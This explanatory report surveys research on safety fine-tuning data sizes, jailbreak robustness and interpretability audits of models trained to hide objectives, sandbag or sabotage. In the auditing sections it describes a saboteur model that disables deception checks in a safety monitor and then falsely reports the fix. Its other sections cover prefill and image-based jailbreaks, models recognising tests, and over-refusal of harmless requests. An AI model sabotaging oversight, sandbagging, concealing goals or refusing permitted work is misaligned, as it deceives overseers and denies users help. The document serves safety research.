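About a thousand examples of safe answers can teach a model to refuse most plainly harmful requests, and with fewer examples protection seems to decline gradually. Models trained on such small sets often do much worse against disguised requests, and later training on harmless data can undo much of the protection.

### Training on safe answers

In supervised safety fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests with safe answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers. A safe answer may be a refusal, an explanation of the danger or an offer of harmless help. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the loss as

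L = −E[ Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ],

where x is the request, yₜ is the token at position t of the desired answer, and π is the probability the model gives that token. E is the average over all examples, which include ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Each request needs only one good answer. Small sets of safe examples have looked sufficient since a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* reports their finding that when refusals make up about 5 per cent of the training data, the model often responds safely to about 95 per cent of toxic prompts.

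### From 1,800 examples to 600

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, varied the number of safety examples. They first trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 52,000 general instructions, which taught it to follow requests without giving it any safety training. They then trained separate copies on 600 to 1,800 safe answers and tested each copy on 2,000 other harmful prompts from the same dataset.

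| Safety examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 0.70% | 12.2% |
| 1,400 | 0.80% | 12.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.00% | 13.0% |
| 800 | 1.85% | 11.4% |
| 600 | 2.75% | 11.4% |

Cutting the set from 1,800 examples to 600 nearly quadruples the number of unsafe answers, from 14 to 55 out of 2,000, although the rate rises by only about two percentage points. Most of the increase comes below 1,000 examples. Between 1,800 and 1,000, the difference is only six answers, which could easily be chance. Protection shows no sudden drop, but it declines faster towards 600 examples, the smallest set tested.

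Li and colleagues tuned the training settings for 1,200 examples and used them at every dataset size. With two passes through the data, the model received about 150 updates on the smallest set and 450 on the largest, so the runs with less data also had less training. A developer with only 600 examples might recover some of the loss by repeating them more often, although repetition did not help with Gao and colleagues' small sets of comparisons.

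Refusals of harmless requests hardly changed with the size of the dataset. But they fell from 12.0 to 1.4 per cent when Li and colleagues added 1,200 examples of helpful answers to requests that merely sound dangerous, while unsafe answers rose only from 0.85 to 1.10 per cent. A developer who cuts the dataset should therefore be reluctant to drop these examples, even though they don't teach refusal.

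### When ten examples are enough

The training objective can matter more than the number of examples. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that lets customers fine-tune an already safe model on their own data. In the main experiment, the customer supplies 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, while the company also trains the model on its own safe examples. With no defence, Google's Gemma 3 4B had a harm score of 51 per cent, which is the share of 1,000 harmful prompts to which it gave an answer that an automatic classifier labelled unsafe.

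At each step, SafeGrad compares the gradient from the customer's data, g_user, with the gradient from the safety examples, g_safe. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the customer's gradient:

g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_safe / |g_safe|²) g_safe.

Yi and colleagues tried two losses for the safety examples. The ordinary loss trains the model to predict the tokens of a written safe answer. The KL loss uses the KL divergence to keep all of the model's next-token probabilities close to those of the original, safe model. With ten examples, the harm score was 31.5 per cent under the ordinary loss and 4.6 per cent under the KL loss. With 20 to 200 examples, the score under the KL loss stayed between 3.5 and 3.9 per cent, while the ordinary loss needed at least 100 examples to reach a comparable level.

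Measured from the undefended 51 per cent, ten examples gave more than 98 per cent of the protection of 200 with the KL loss, but about 41 per cent with the ordinary loss. The ordinary loss uses a written answer, which identifies one correct token at each position, while the KL loss uses the original model's probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ten examples with the KL loss therefore draw on the original model's safety training, so the result applies only to preserving safety in a model that already has it.

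The KL loss also used almost twice as much GPU memory and time as the ordinary loss, because the original model has to run alongside the new one. It suits a developer who has little data but plenty of compute. Even with 100 examples, the ordinary loss does not always match the KL loss. In a test where the score without a defence was 54 per cent, the ordinary loss still gave 11.7 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent for the KL loss.

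### Does fine-tuning only redirect what the model knows?

A common explanation for the success of small sets, shared by Li and colleagues, is that the pretraining data already includes text about crime, danger and refusal, so fine-tuning only has to connect them. If this is right, a few examples should be enough where the model can already recognise the harm and respond to it, and far more should be needed where it can't.

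In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained safe models on 100 harmful examples, then tried to repair them by training on a single refusal for ten passes. On 330 malicious instructions, the harmful training raised the attack success rate for Llama 3 8B from 1.5 to 95.5 per cent, and the repair reduced it to zero. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose from 12.1 to 98.8 per cent and then fell to 10.0. The gradients from safety examples lay mostly in a few directions, nearly opposite to those from harmful examples, so training on one refusal could move the weights almost directly back.

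The researchers selected that refusal from 256 candidates, using the harmful data and the original safe model to judge which would work best. The models had also been through safety training before the harmful fine-tuning. The experiment is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning leaves much of the earlier safety training intact underneath, but it can't show how many examples a model needs to learn safe behaviour for the first time.

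A model with no safety training can need many more examples. Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dialectics of Alignment*, fine-tuned Mistral 7B on safe, informative answers to four kinds of harmful request. On average, 16 per cent of its answers were safe before fine-tuning, 16 per cent after 800 examples and 74 per cent after 8,000. Li and colleagues' Llama model did far better with 600 examples, but it had already learned to follow instructions. After 800 examples, the Mistral model's answers scored below 2 out of 10 for informativeness, which suggests that it still had trouble answering questions at all.

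Hashemzadeh and colleagues got much better results from the same 800 examples by changing what they trained. They first built add-on modules from large amounts of harmful text, then used the safe examples only to train a router, a small component that chooses which modules to use for each token. This raised safe answers in the four categories to about 83 per cent. The router can't store knowledge about drugs or cybercrime, so the examples must have taught it to use what the modules contained. The explanation therefore holds in a limited form, in that a few examples can redirect knowledge and skills a model has but are a poor way to supply missing ones.

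### Which examples to keep

Adding safety examples from a bad dataset can make a model less safe than adding none. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safe models for seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples, or roughly 70 to 100 per task. For Llama 3 8B, the average attack success rate was 20 per cent with no safety examples, 7.5 per cent with random examples from the Aegis dataset, and 59 per cent with random examples from BeaverTails. In a further test on the mathematics task, increasing the share of BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. The researchers blame noisy examples. A developer using BeaverTails could have improved protection by removing its examples.

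To fix this, they looked for examples that correct a weakness. They compared the model's internal activations for its own answer with those for the dataset's safe answer, and kept the examples where the safe answer added the strongest signal of refusal. With the same number of examples, this reduced the BeaverTails figure from 59 to 14 per cent and the Aegis figure from 7.5 to 4.3 per cent.

Li and colleagues selected for variety instead. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that activate more often on harmful prompts, then chose short prompts that together covered as many of these features as possible. With 1,200 examples chosen this way, 10 per cent of answers to disguised requests were unsafe, compared with 20 per cent with 1,200 random examples. Careful selection can therefore make up for a considerable cut in the number of examples, if the developer still has a large pool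 to select from.

The wording of the answers matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared sets of 256 to 2,048 safety examples. Models trained only on reasons for declining refused fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements, and larger sets did not change this.

### Disguised requests and unfamiliar subjects

Small safety datasets seem to work best on plain requests such as "How do I hack into someone's phone?" Li and colleagues also compared full safety datasets with random samples of 2,400 examples, on both plain requests and jailbreak prompts. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on SALAD-Bench, one of their benchmarks.

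| Model and dataset | Examples | Plain requests | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 5.7% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1, WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 5.9% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.1, TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1, TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5, WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 5.4% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5, WildJailbreak | 2,400 | 3.4% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5, TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
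| Qwen3.5, TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 1.8% | 6.8% |

In two of the four comparisons, the cut barely affected answers to plain requests but more than doubled or tripled unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts. The other two showed no such increase. Llama lost protection with one dataset and Qwen with the other, so a developer can't assume that a cut that was harmless for one model will be harmless for another.

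Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar gap in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, where they trained LLaVA-v1.5 7B, a model that accepts images, on subsets of 100 to 2,000 safety examples. A small subset was enough to improve the model's answers to plain harmful requests, but its resistance to a simple attack, which told it to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's", kept improving as the set grew. Even after training on the full dataset, the model failed on 12 per cent of these attacks, compared with 0.2 per cent of the same requests without the added instruction.

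Harmful requests on new subjects cause less trouble than those disguised in new ways. Zong and colleagues removed all privacy-related examples from a 500-image training set, and the model still refused every harmful privacy request in their test. Hashemzadeh and colleagues trained a router on safe answers in four categories. In 15 other categories, about 87 per cent of its answers were safe, slightly more than in the original four.

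In a study by Zong and colleagues, safety training on text did not carry over to images. After training on text-only safety examples, the model refused all harmful requests written as plain text, but an attack that puts the harmful request in a picture still succeeded 87 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent before training. When the examples included images, the attack never succeeded. A developer cutting a dataset can probably drop some examples from a well-covered subject, but shouldn't drop the only examples of a particular kind of input.

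### Safety that later training removes

Developers and their customers often continue to train a model after its safety training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) tested three base models before and after this further training. Each model was first trained on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers and 9,000 harmless examples, then on another 10,000 harmless examples. The safe answers were stock refusals in one version and explanations of what was wrong with the particular request in another. The figures are the share of harmful answers to a standard set of malicious instructions.

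| Model | Stock refusals, at first | Stock refusals, later | Tailored answers, at first | Tailored answers, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49% | 75% | 29% | 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 87% | 11% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42% | 80% | 35% | 61% |

Models trained on tailored answers did better at both stages, but they still ended up giving harmful answers most of the time. The researchers argue that a stock refusal is easy to learn and easy to lose because it has little connection to the request. In a separate test, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, in roughly 100 training steps. A rapid fall in unsafe answers may therefore mean only that the model has memorised a phrase.

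Training on comparisons did not solve the problem. The same researchers trained another version of Mistral on 10,000 comparisons, using a method that needs no reward model. The share of its answers that were harmful fell to 0.06 per cent, so a test at that stage would have made it look almost perfectly safe, but the share rose to 75 per cent after the harmless training.

Some of this rise would have happened without any safety examples. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested a known jailbreak on three chat models, with and without extra training on comparisons. Harmless fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 3 to 44 per cent in the models with the extra training, and from 41 to 74 per cent in those without it. The gap between the two, which measures the protection due to the extra training, shrank from 38 percentage points to 30. So 78 per cent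 of that protection remained, even though the attack succeeded about 16 times as often against the models with the extra training.

There seems to be no published study that varies the number of safety examples and measures how much protection survives later training. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues used 1,000 throughout, so their results can't show whether protection would fade faster with 500 or more slowly with 5,000. A developer who carries out the later training can add safety examples again at the end, and the one-shot experiment suggests that very few may be enough. The developer can't do this for customers who download the model and train it themselves.

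### Smooth curves on easy tests

Most experiments that tested several dataset sizes show gradual change. In Li and colleagues' tests, unsafe answers rose steadily as the set shrank, and the safety of Hashemzadeh and colleagues' router fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. Guan and colleagues also found that training on comparisons improved resistance to attack as the data grew. The SafeGrad curve with the KL loss is almost flat down to ten examples. The largest known change is in Mistral, whose safe answers fell from 74 to 16 per cent between 8,000 and 800 examples. No sizes in between were measured, so that decline could be gradual or sudden.

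These curves mostly show how a model behaves immediately after training, and Li and colleagues' sweep drew its test prompts from the same dataset as its training examples. On such a test, 600 examples can look almost as good as 1,800. Before relying on the smaller set, a developer should compare models trained on each set, using jailbreak prompts and every kind of input the model accepts, and repeat the comparison after a round of harmless fine-tuning.

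## What happens to interpretability audits with less time, access or staff?

Losing some of its hours probably harms an interpretability audit less than losing access to the training data or losing the person who reads the results. Most of the evidence comes from auditing games, in which one team plants a fault in a model and other auditors try to find it without knowing what it is. No published game seems to vary only the auditors' hours, so the times that different teams needed are the best available guide to how audits get worse with less time.

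### What an audit spends its budget on

In an audit, the auditors first obtain the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and build tools to read its activations. They then explore, usually by talking to the model, recording anything odd and checking which features are active when it happens. They form hypotheses about the cause, test them with new prompts or a search of the training data, and write a report for the developer to act on.

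Preparing for an audit takes largely the same resources however long the audit lasts. Training a sparse autoencoder takes as much compute for a one-day audit as for a one-month audit, and someone has to approve the auditors' access and assemble the data in either case. The resources needed for the later stages grow with the hours of investigation.

Some newer tools need a substantial training run of their own. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into ordinary sentences. It uses two language models that start as copies of the model under audit. One describes an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction. Reconstruction improved roughly in proportion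 to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so stopping training early should make the tool worse only gradually.

Fixed costs make an audit more sensitive to cuts than its total budget suggests. Let f be the share of the full budget that goes on fixed costs, and b the share of the budget that remains after a cut. If the developer still pays every fixed cost, the share of investigation hours left is

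(b − f) / (1 − f).

If preparing the tools takes 60 per cent of an audit's budget, a 10 per cent cut removes a quarter of the hours left for using them, and a 40 per cent cut removes all of those hours. If preparation takes only 20 per cent, the 10 per cent cut removes an eighth of the hours and the 40 per cent cut removes half. An audit with expensive tools therefore needs a large minimum budget, unless the developer can reuse tools from an earlier audit or do without some of them.

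### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-documented auditing game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to behave in ways it had learned would score highly with reward models, even when users would not want this. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these errors. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the objective when questioned.

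Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three had its weights and training data. The fourth, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send it prompts. The teams could spend about a day exploring freely and up to two more days explaining one odd behaviour, the model's habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself. To win, a team had to trace this habit to the model's knowledge of reward-model errors and list more than 90 per cent of the errors.

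| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Serial hours | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A feature for reward-model bias | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Odd behaviours, then a feature for reward-model bias | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Keywords from the model's answers, then a data search | 6 | 10 |
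| 4 | Prompts only | Did not find it | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Serial hours are the hours when at least one team member was working, and researcher-hours are the total hours worked by all members. Both exclude the time after the team discovered that the model knew about the fictional errors, because listing the errors was easy from then on.

The invented documents made up only one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million text sequences in the main data sample. Team 1 was a single researcher, who fed the model phrases based on the game's own instructions and checked which features became active. The second phrase activated a feature for reward-model bias, which led directly to the documents. Team 2 first chatted with the model and listed its strange habits. It then moved from one related feature to another, and eventually found a feature similar to Team 1's by giving the model the list of habits.

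Team 3 used prefill attacks, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team chose openings that looked like private notes and drew hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for in the data. (It reached the documents slightly sooner by searching for a fictional person's name, a lucky accident of the set-up.)

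Team 4 came close when it asked the model to rate its own sycophancy from 1 to 10 and got an average answer of 8.5. But the team found fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours and never found their cause, although asking the model about the Oxford study by name would have produced a description of all 52 errors.

### What a time limit would have done

The next table counts how many of the three successful teams would have made the discovery under a shorter limit.

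| Limit | Finished, if the limit is on serial hours | Finished, if the limit is on researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| 5 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 8 hours | 2 | 1 |
| 12 hours | 3 | 2 |

One fewer team would have succeeded if the calendar time had been cut from 12 hours to eight, and two fewer if it had been cut to five. Averaged over many teams, the decline might look smooth, but a developer normally has only one team. If that team had been Team 2, a 10-hour limit would have left the developer with a list of the model's strange habits and no explanation for them.

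Fixed costs would make the decline steeper. Suppose preparation takes 60 per cent of the full budget and the rest pays for 12 serial hours. A 10 per cent cut would then leave nine hours, enough for two of the three teams, and a 30 per cent cut would leave three hours, enough only for Team 1.

These counts are only a rough guide because the teams differed in size and skill as well as time, and Teams 1 and 2 could train their sparse autoencoders before the clock started. Marks and colleagues had also planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but one member in New York found the documents before most of the Californian members were awake. The organisers then moved that researcher, and anyone who had seen the solution, into a separate team, which became Team 1. Its 1.5 hours is therefore the fastest time from the original group, and Team 2 is the rest of that group.

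The game may also have been unusually easy for anyone with the training data, because documents in it stated the secret outright. If a fault came from many small influences spread across the data, there might be no such document to find, and the auditors could need far more than 12 hours.

### Which kind of access matters

Team 4 spent more than twice as many researcher-hours as Team 2 and about seven times as many as Team 3, but the extra hours did not make up for the access it lacked. Marks and colleagues think that without the training data, Team 4 had too many explanations to consider. For instance, it couldn't rule out that the developer had trained the model directly to show each odd habit, which the training data would have shown to be unlikely.

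Lacking the data probably hurt Team 4 more than lacking the weights. Team 3 had the weights but never used them, so its main advantage over Team 4 was the data. Team 3's members may also have known more about how Anthropic trains models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount an earlier finding that AI agents could win this game with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. Marks and colleagues found that semantic search, which finds passages similar in meaning to a query, could have reproduced Team 1's success using only a small language model. Other uses of sparse autoencoders outperformed this search. Still, a developer who gives auditors the training data may be able to save the cost of a sparse autoencoder and lose little.

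Results with natural language autoencoders weaken the case that auditors need the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents the same model to audit, and some agents found the root cause using only conversation and an autoencoder whose own training text did not include the invented documents. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, and the autoencoder's description of the model's activations referred to known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders trained on similar general text did not reliably help.

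This substitute needs access to the model's internals, so it would not have helped Team 4. Its results also depend on how it is prepared. When the researchers trained the tool on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, its descriptions included individual biases but never reward models. The tool's descriptions also include false details, so auditors need time to check them.

More data can make an audit worse. Agents that could search only the pretraining data, where the invented documents were, did better than agents that could also search the data from later training. Agents with access to both mostly searched the later data, apparently because they expected the fault to come from there. A developer can't know in advance which data to leave out, but the result shows that extra access is of limited use to auditors who lack the time or judgement to search all of it.

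Auditors can also use activations to look for signs that a model is treating a conversation as a test, and neither prompts nor training data can replace them for this. In Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such signs in more than 5 per cent of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model's written output never mentioned a test. Some of these signals may be noise, since the rate in ordinary coding sessions was 4 per cent. But an auditor who sees only the answers can't tell whether a model behaves well because it has recognised the test.

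### Replacing auditors with AI agents

A developer short of staff may hand the investigation to AI agents. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools had solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13 per cent of its runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

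The combining agent started from ten randomly chosen reports, according to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes on the project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. If each report independently has a 13 per cent chance of being right, at least one of the ten is right about 75 per cent of the time. On that assumption, the combining agent did only as well as about four runs would if someone always recognised a correct report. In roughly a third of cases or more, it probably had a correct report and still gave the wrong answer.

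Boyer also notes that each run took three to eight hours. Ten parallel runs would finish within about eight hours but use 30 to 80 hours of agent time. Halving the number of runs would lower the chance of a correct report from 75 to 50 per cent, a gradual loss. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the success rate could be lower on an unfamiliar model.

A larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four trained for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to name ten possible behaviours, and a run succeeded if any was right.

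| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's part | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

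The three best tools use only the audited model's outputs. Each has a second AI model write 20 or 100 varied inputs, then returns all the responses at once. When the agent had to write these inputs itself, one at a time, the same techniques were no better than chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model, though they helped in some individual cases. On one version, they raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8, but three other tools detected it in 14 or 15.

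An extra tool can also use up an agent's limited attention. Agents that read the red-teaming transcripts questioned the model roughly one-third as often as agents with only chat, and they often pursued the transcripts' themes instead of looking for new ones. In a shorter account of the project, Sheshadri and colleagues report that agents also underused helpful tools, trying one only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. On the models hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

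AuditBench doesn't show how quickly success falls as the investigation gets shorter. Its appendices report results for different strengths of intervention on the activations and different thresholds for filtering features, but not for token limits other than 25,000. The limit doesn't count the tools' output, so the agents with batch tools saw far more of the model's behaviour on the same nominal budget. Some of the gain from 35.5 to 58.0 per cent may therefore come from extra compute.

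The missing sweep of token limits would be fairly easy to run because the models and the agent are public. Testing five limits with one set of tools would take 4,480 runs, compared with more than 11,000 for the 13 sets of tools. Researchers should use a newer model as the investigator, since a stronger agent might make better use of its tools.

### Two hours of human reading

Automation can also fail after it has found the evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign versions for comparison. In one test, a safety monitor was crashing and needed repair. A saboteur edited the monitor so that it no longer checked for deception, then reported that the problem was fixed.

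An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model from some 700 starting instructions, as in Anthropic's real pre-release audits. It scored every transcript and wrote a summary. A human auditor, Sam Bowman, then had two hours to judge all five models and classified every one correctly. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only the most blatant of the three saboteurs.

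The agent had scored nearly all of the other two saboteurs' incriminating transcripts correctly, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of results. All five models sometimes behaved badly in erratic ways, which hid the sabotage in the averages. In an invented example, 20 of 2,100 transcripts show sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 2. The overall average is 2.08, hardly different from that of a harmless model. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

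Human review on this scale takes very little time. The five models produced about 10,500 transcripts in total. At two minutes each, a person can read 60 in two hours, or about 0.6 per cent of them. Skipping those two hours would have reduced the number of saboteurs found from three to one. Without the automated scores, Bowman would have had to pick the 60 transcripts almost at random.

Anthropic's earlier work also depended on a human reader. One of its 2025 agents uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts for a human to review. According to Boyer, the agent made 510 attempts and a filter kept the 60 most concerning, few enough for one person to review.

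The saboteur test may exaggerate or understate the value of a human reader. The average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5. An agent that put the worst transcripts at the top of its summary might also have caught them. Bowman, the human reader, also reads transcripts in Anthropic's real audits, so a less experienced reader might have missed more. The researchers did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. If sabotage looks like honest mistakes, even an experienced reader may not spot it in a few transcripts.

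### When the auditors run out of time

Time matters more once auditors have a method that works. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team to find which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they performed below their real ability in tests. Two were sandbagging and three were benign. Some models also had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors, such as using too many double negatives.

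The team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. It classified one model in five correctly, and concluded that the only model fit for release was Cedar, one of the two sandbaggers. Readings of Cedar's activations had pointed to deception, but the team didn't trust them enough.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct worked answer improved its performance so much that the team's confidence that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25 to 96 per cent. The team also cleared one benign model. But its confidence about Oak, the other sandbagger, fell from 93 to 49 per cent, so the team's final score was two out of five.

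Oak underperformed only on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and the team ran out of time before it could try the training method on them. When Taylor and colleagues later did so, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, which they believe would have convinced the team. They also think the method would have cleared another benign model, Yew, which the team had no time to train. With a little more time, the team might have classified four of the five models correctly.

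The audit achieved less in its first 160 hours, without the right access, than in the next 80 with it, and a few more hours might then have doubled the score. But the second period benefited from work done in the first, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effect of access from that of time.

### What small games can't settle

Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models (including five from a practice round) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate a detection rate. Two correct answers out of five are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent. The earlier game's sample is also too small. If teams with data access had only a 40 per cent chance of winning, all three would still win in about 6 per cent of games. Team 4's failure is a single result, and a team with a 90 per cent chance of success would still fail one time in ten.

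Measuring how shorter hours affect human auditors would take a large experiment. Researchers would need nearly 40 teams at each time budget to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a detection rate of 80 per cent from one of 50 per cent. They would also need new auditors for each budget, since nobody can play the same auditing game again after learning the answer. AI agents can repeat a game from the same starting point thousands of times, so they are the practical way to measure how the detection rate changes with the time allowed, although they make some mistakes that people would not.

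### Is it better to cut hours?

On current evidence, a developer who has to save money on an audit should shorten the investigation moderately before removing data access or the human reader. The results for data access and human review come from very few cases, but both have a plausible cause. Team 4 could not rule out explanations that the training data would have eliminated, and the automated agent's averaging hid evidence it had already found.

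Some cuts also save much more than others. Stopping a developer's auditors from searching its training data would save almost nothing, because the developer already has the data and searching it takes little compute. Cutting the human review in the saboteur test, which took two hours, would also save almost nothing. Shortening the investigation saves more, and so does leaving out a sparse autoencoder that the auditors would hardly use.

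Giving access to outside auditors is riskier for the developer because its data or weights could leak. The developer could reduce that risk by having the auditors work on its premises, using its computers. It would be easier to give them more days in which they can only prompt the model, but Team 4's 70 hours suggest that this may not help much.

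## How should a cut be divided among the methods?

When a developer must cut its safety budget by a third, taking a third from every method rarely keeps the most protection, though it treats the teams equally. The best division depends on the shapes of the methods' degradation curves and on whether the methods miss the same faults.

### Spreading a cut under diminishing returns

Take two methods that prevent different harms, so that their protection adds up. If the last $1,000 spent on red-teaming prevents three harmful outcomes and the last $1,000 spent on preference data prevents one, moving $1,000 from data to red-teaming prevents about two more. With diminishing returns, each further transfer gains less, and the developer should stop when the last $1,000 does equal good in both places. In symbols, the developer maximises P₁(b₁) + P₂(B − b₁), where B is the total budget. Setting the derivative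 to zero gives

P₁′(b₁) = P₂′(b₂).

Often two methods guard against the same harm, and their chances of failure multiply. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss as f(x) × g(y) × S. Here f is the chance that a system fails, g is the chance that a failure leads to harm, S is the average size of the harm, and x and y are the amounts spent on reducing f and g. For a fixed total, the loss is smallest when g|f′| = f|g′|. Dividing both sides by fg gives

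|f′|/f = |g′|/g,

so the last dollar spent on each should remove the same percentage of the failures that remain.

Their main case is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. On their assumed figures, better testing would have reduced the expected loss to $45 million, and closer human oversight to about $74 million. By the same formula, both together would have reduced it to $7.5 million. Closer oversight therefore reduces the expected loss by about $370 million without the better testing, but by less than $40 million with it. A developer that cuts one layer should be more reluctant to cut the other, because the remaining layer now prevents more harm.

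Even when the curves are smooth, cutting every method by the same percentage is rarely best. *Optimal allocation of attentional resource to multiple items with unequal relevance* (2018) examines how to divide attention among items when some matter more than others. One of its curves gives a benefit of 1 − e^(−0.1κ) for κ units of attention. The table applies that curve to a red team that divides its hours between two kinds of harm, one responsible for 70 per cent of the expected damage and the other for 30 per cent.

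| Total hours | Hours on the larger harm | Hours on the smaller harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54 | 46 |
| 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

When the total falls from 100 hours to 20, each kind of harm loses 40 hours, which is 74 per cent of the larger harm's time and 87 per cent of the smaller's. With only five hours, the team should ignore the smaller harm, even though the curve has no floor. But AISI's experts broke some neglected safeguards in ten minutes, so the first hour on a neglected harm may be worth far more than this curve implies.

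### Keeping a method above its floor or closing it

The equal-return rule can lead to the worst division when the curves are S-shaped. The hypothetical S-shaped method from earlier prevents 1,000 harmful outcomes at full budget and 192 at half. If a developer has two such methods and enough money to fund only one fully, an even split satisfies the rule but prevents 384 outcomes, while funding one method fully and closing the other prevents 1,000.

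*Censored Semi-Bandits* (Verma, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2019) studies the extreme case, in which spending below a threshold achieves nothing and spending above it adds nothing. Its example is a police force that assigns patrols to streets. The paper shows that finding the best division is a knapsack problem: the force gives each street exactly its threshold or nothing, and picks the set of streets where patrols prevent the most crime within its budget.

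The best set of methods to keep can change abruptly as the budget shrinks. In an invented example, red-teaming needs five units and prevents 500 harmful outcomes, an audit needs four and prevents 360, and adversarial training needs three and prevents 270. With eight units, the developer should drop the audit and keep the other two, which together prevent 770. With seven, it should drop red-teaming and keep the audit and adversarial training, which together prevent 630. If it had already dismissed its auditors when the budget fell to eight, the most it could prevent with seven would be 500, by keeping only red-teaming. The developer should therefore estimate how likely another cut is before it drops any method.

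The calculation becomes difficult when there are many S-shaped curves. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) notes that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. This hardly matters for four safety methods, because twenty units can be split among them in only 1,771 ways. A computer can check them all in an instant, so finding the best split is much easier than finding out what the curves look like.

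### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. Method A misses a share e^(−b/5) of faults when it has b units of budget. Method B misses 40 per cent of faults if it has at least four units and all of them if it has less. The two methods miss faults independently, and a fault does harm only if both miss it, so the share of harmful faults is the product of the shares each method misses. With ten units, the developer gives six to A and four to B. Method A then misses 30 per cent, and together they miss 12 per cent.

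The developer now has to halve the budget.

| Division of five units | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to A, 2 to B (proportional) | 55% | 100% | 55% |
| 5 to A, none to B | 37% | 100% | 37% |
| 1 to A, 4 to B | 82% | 40% | 33% |

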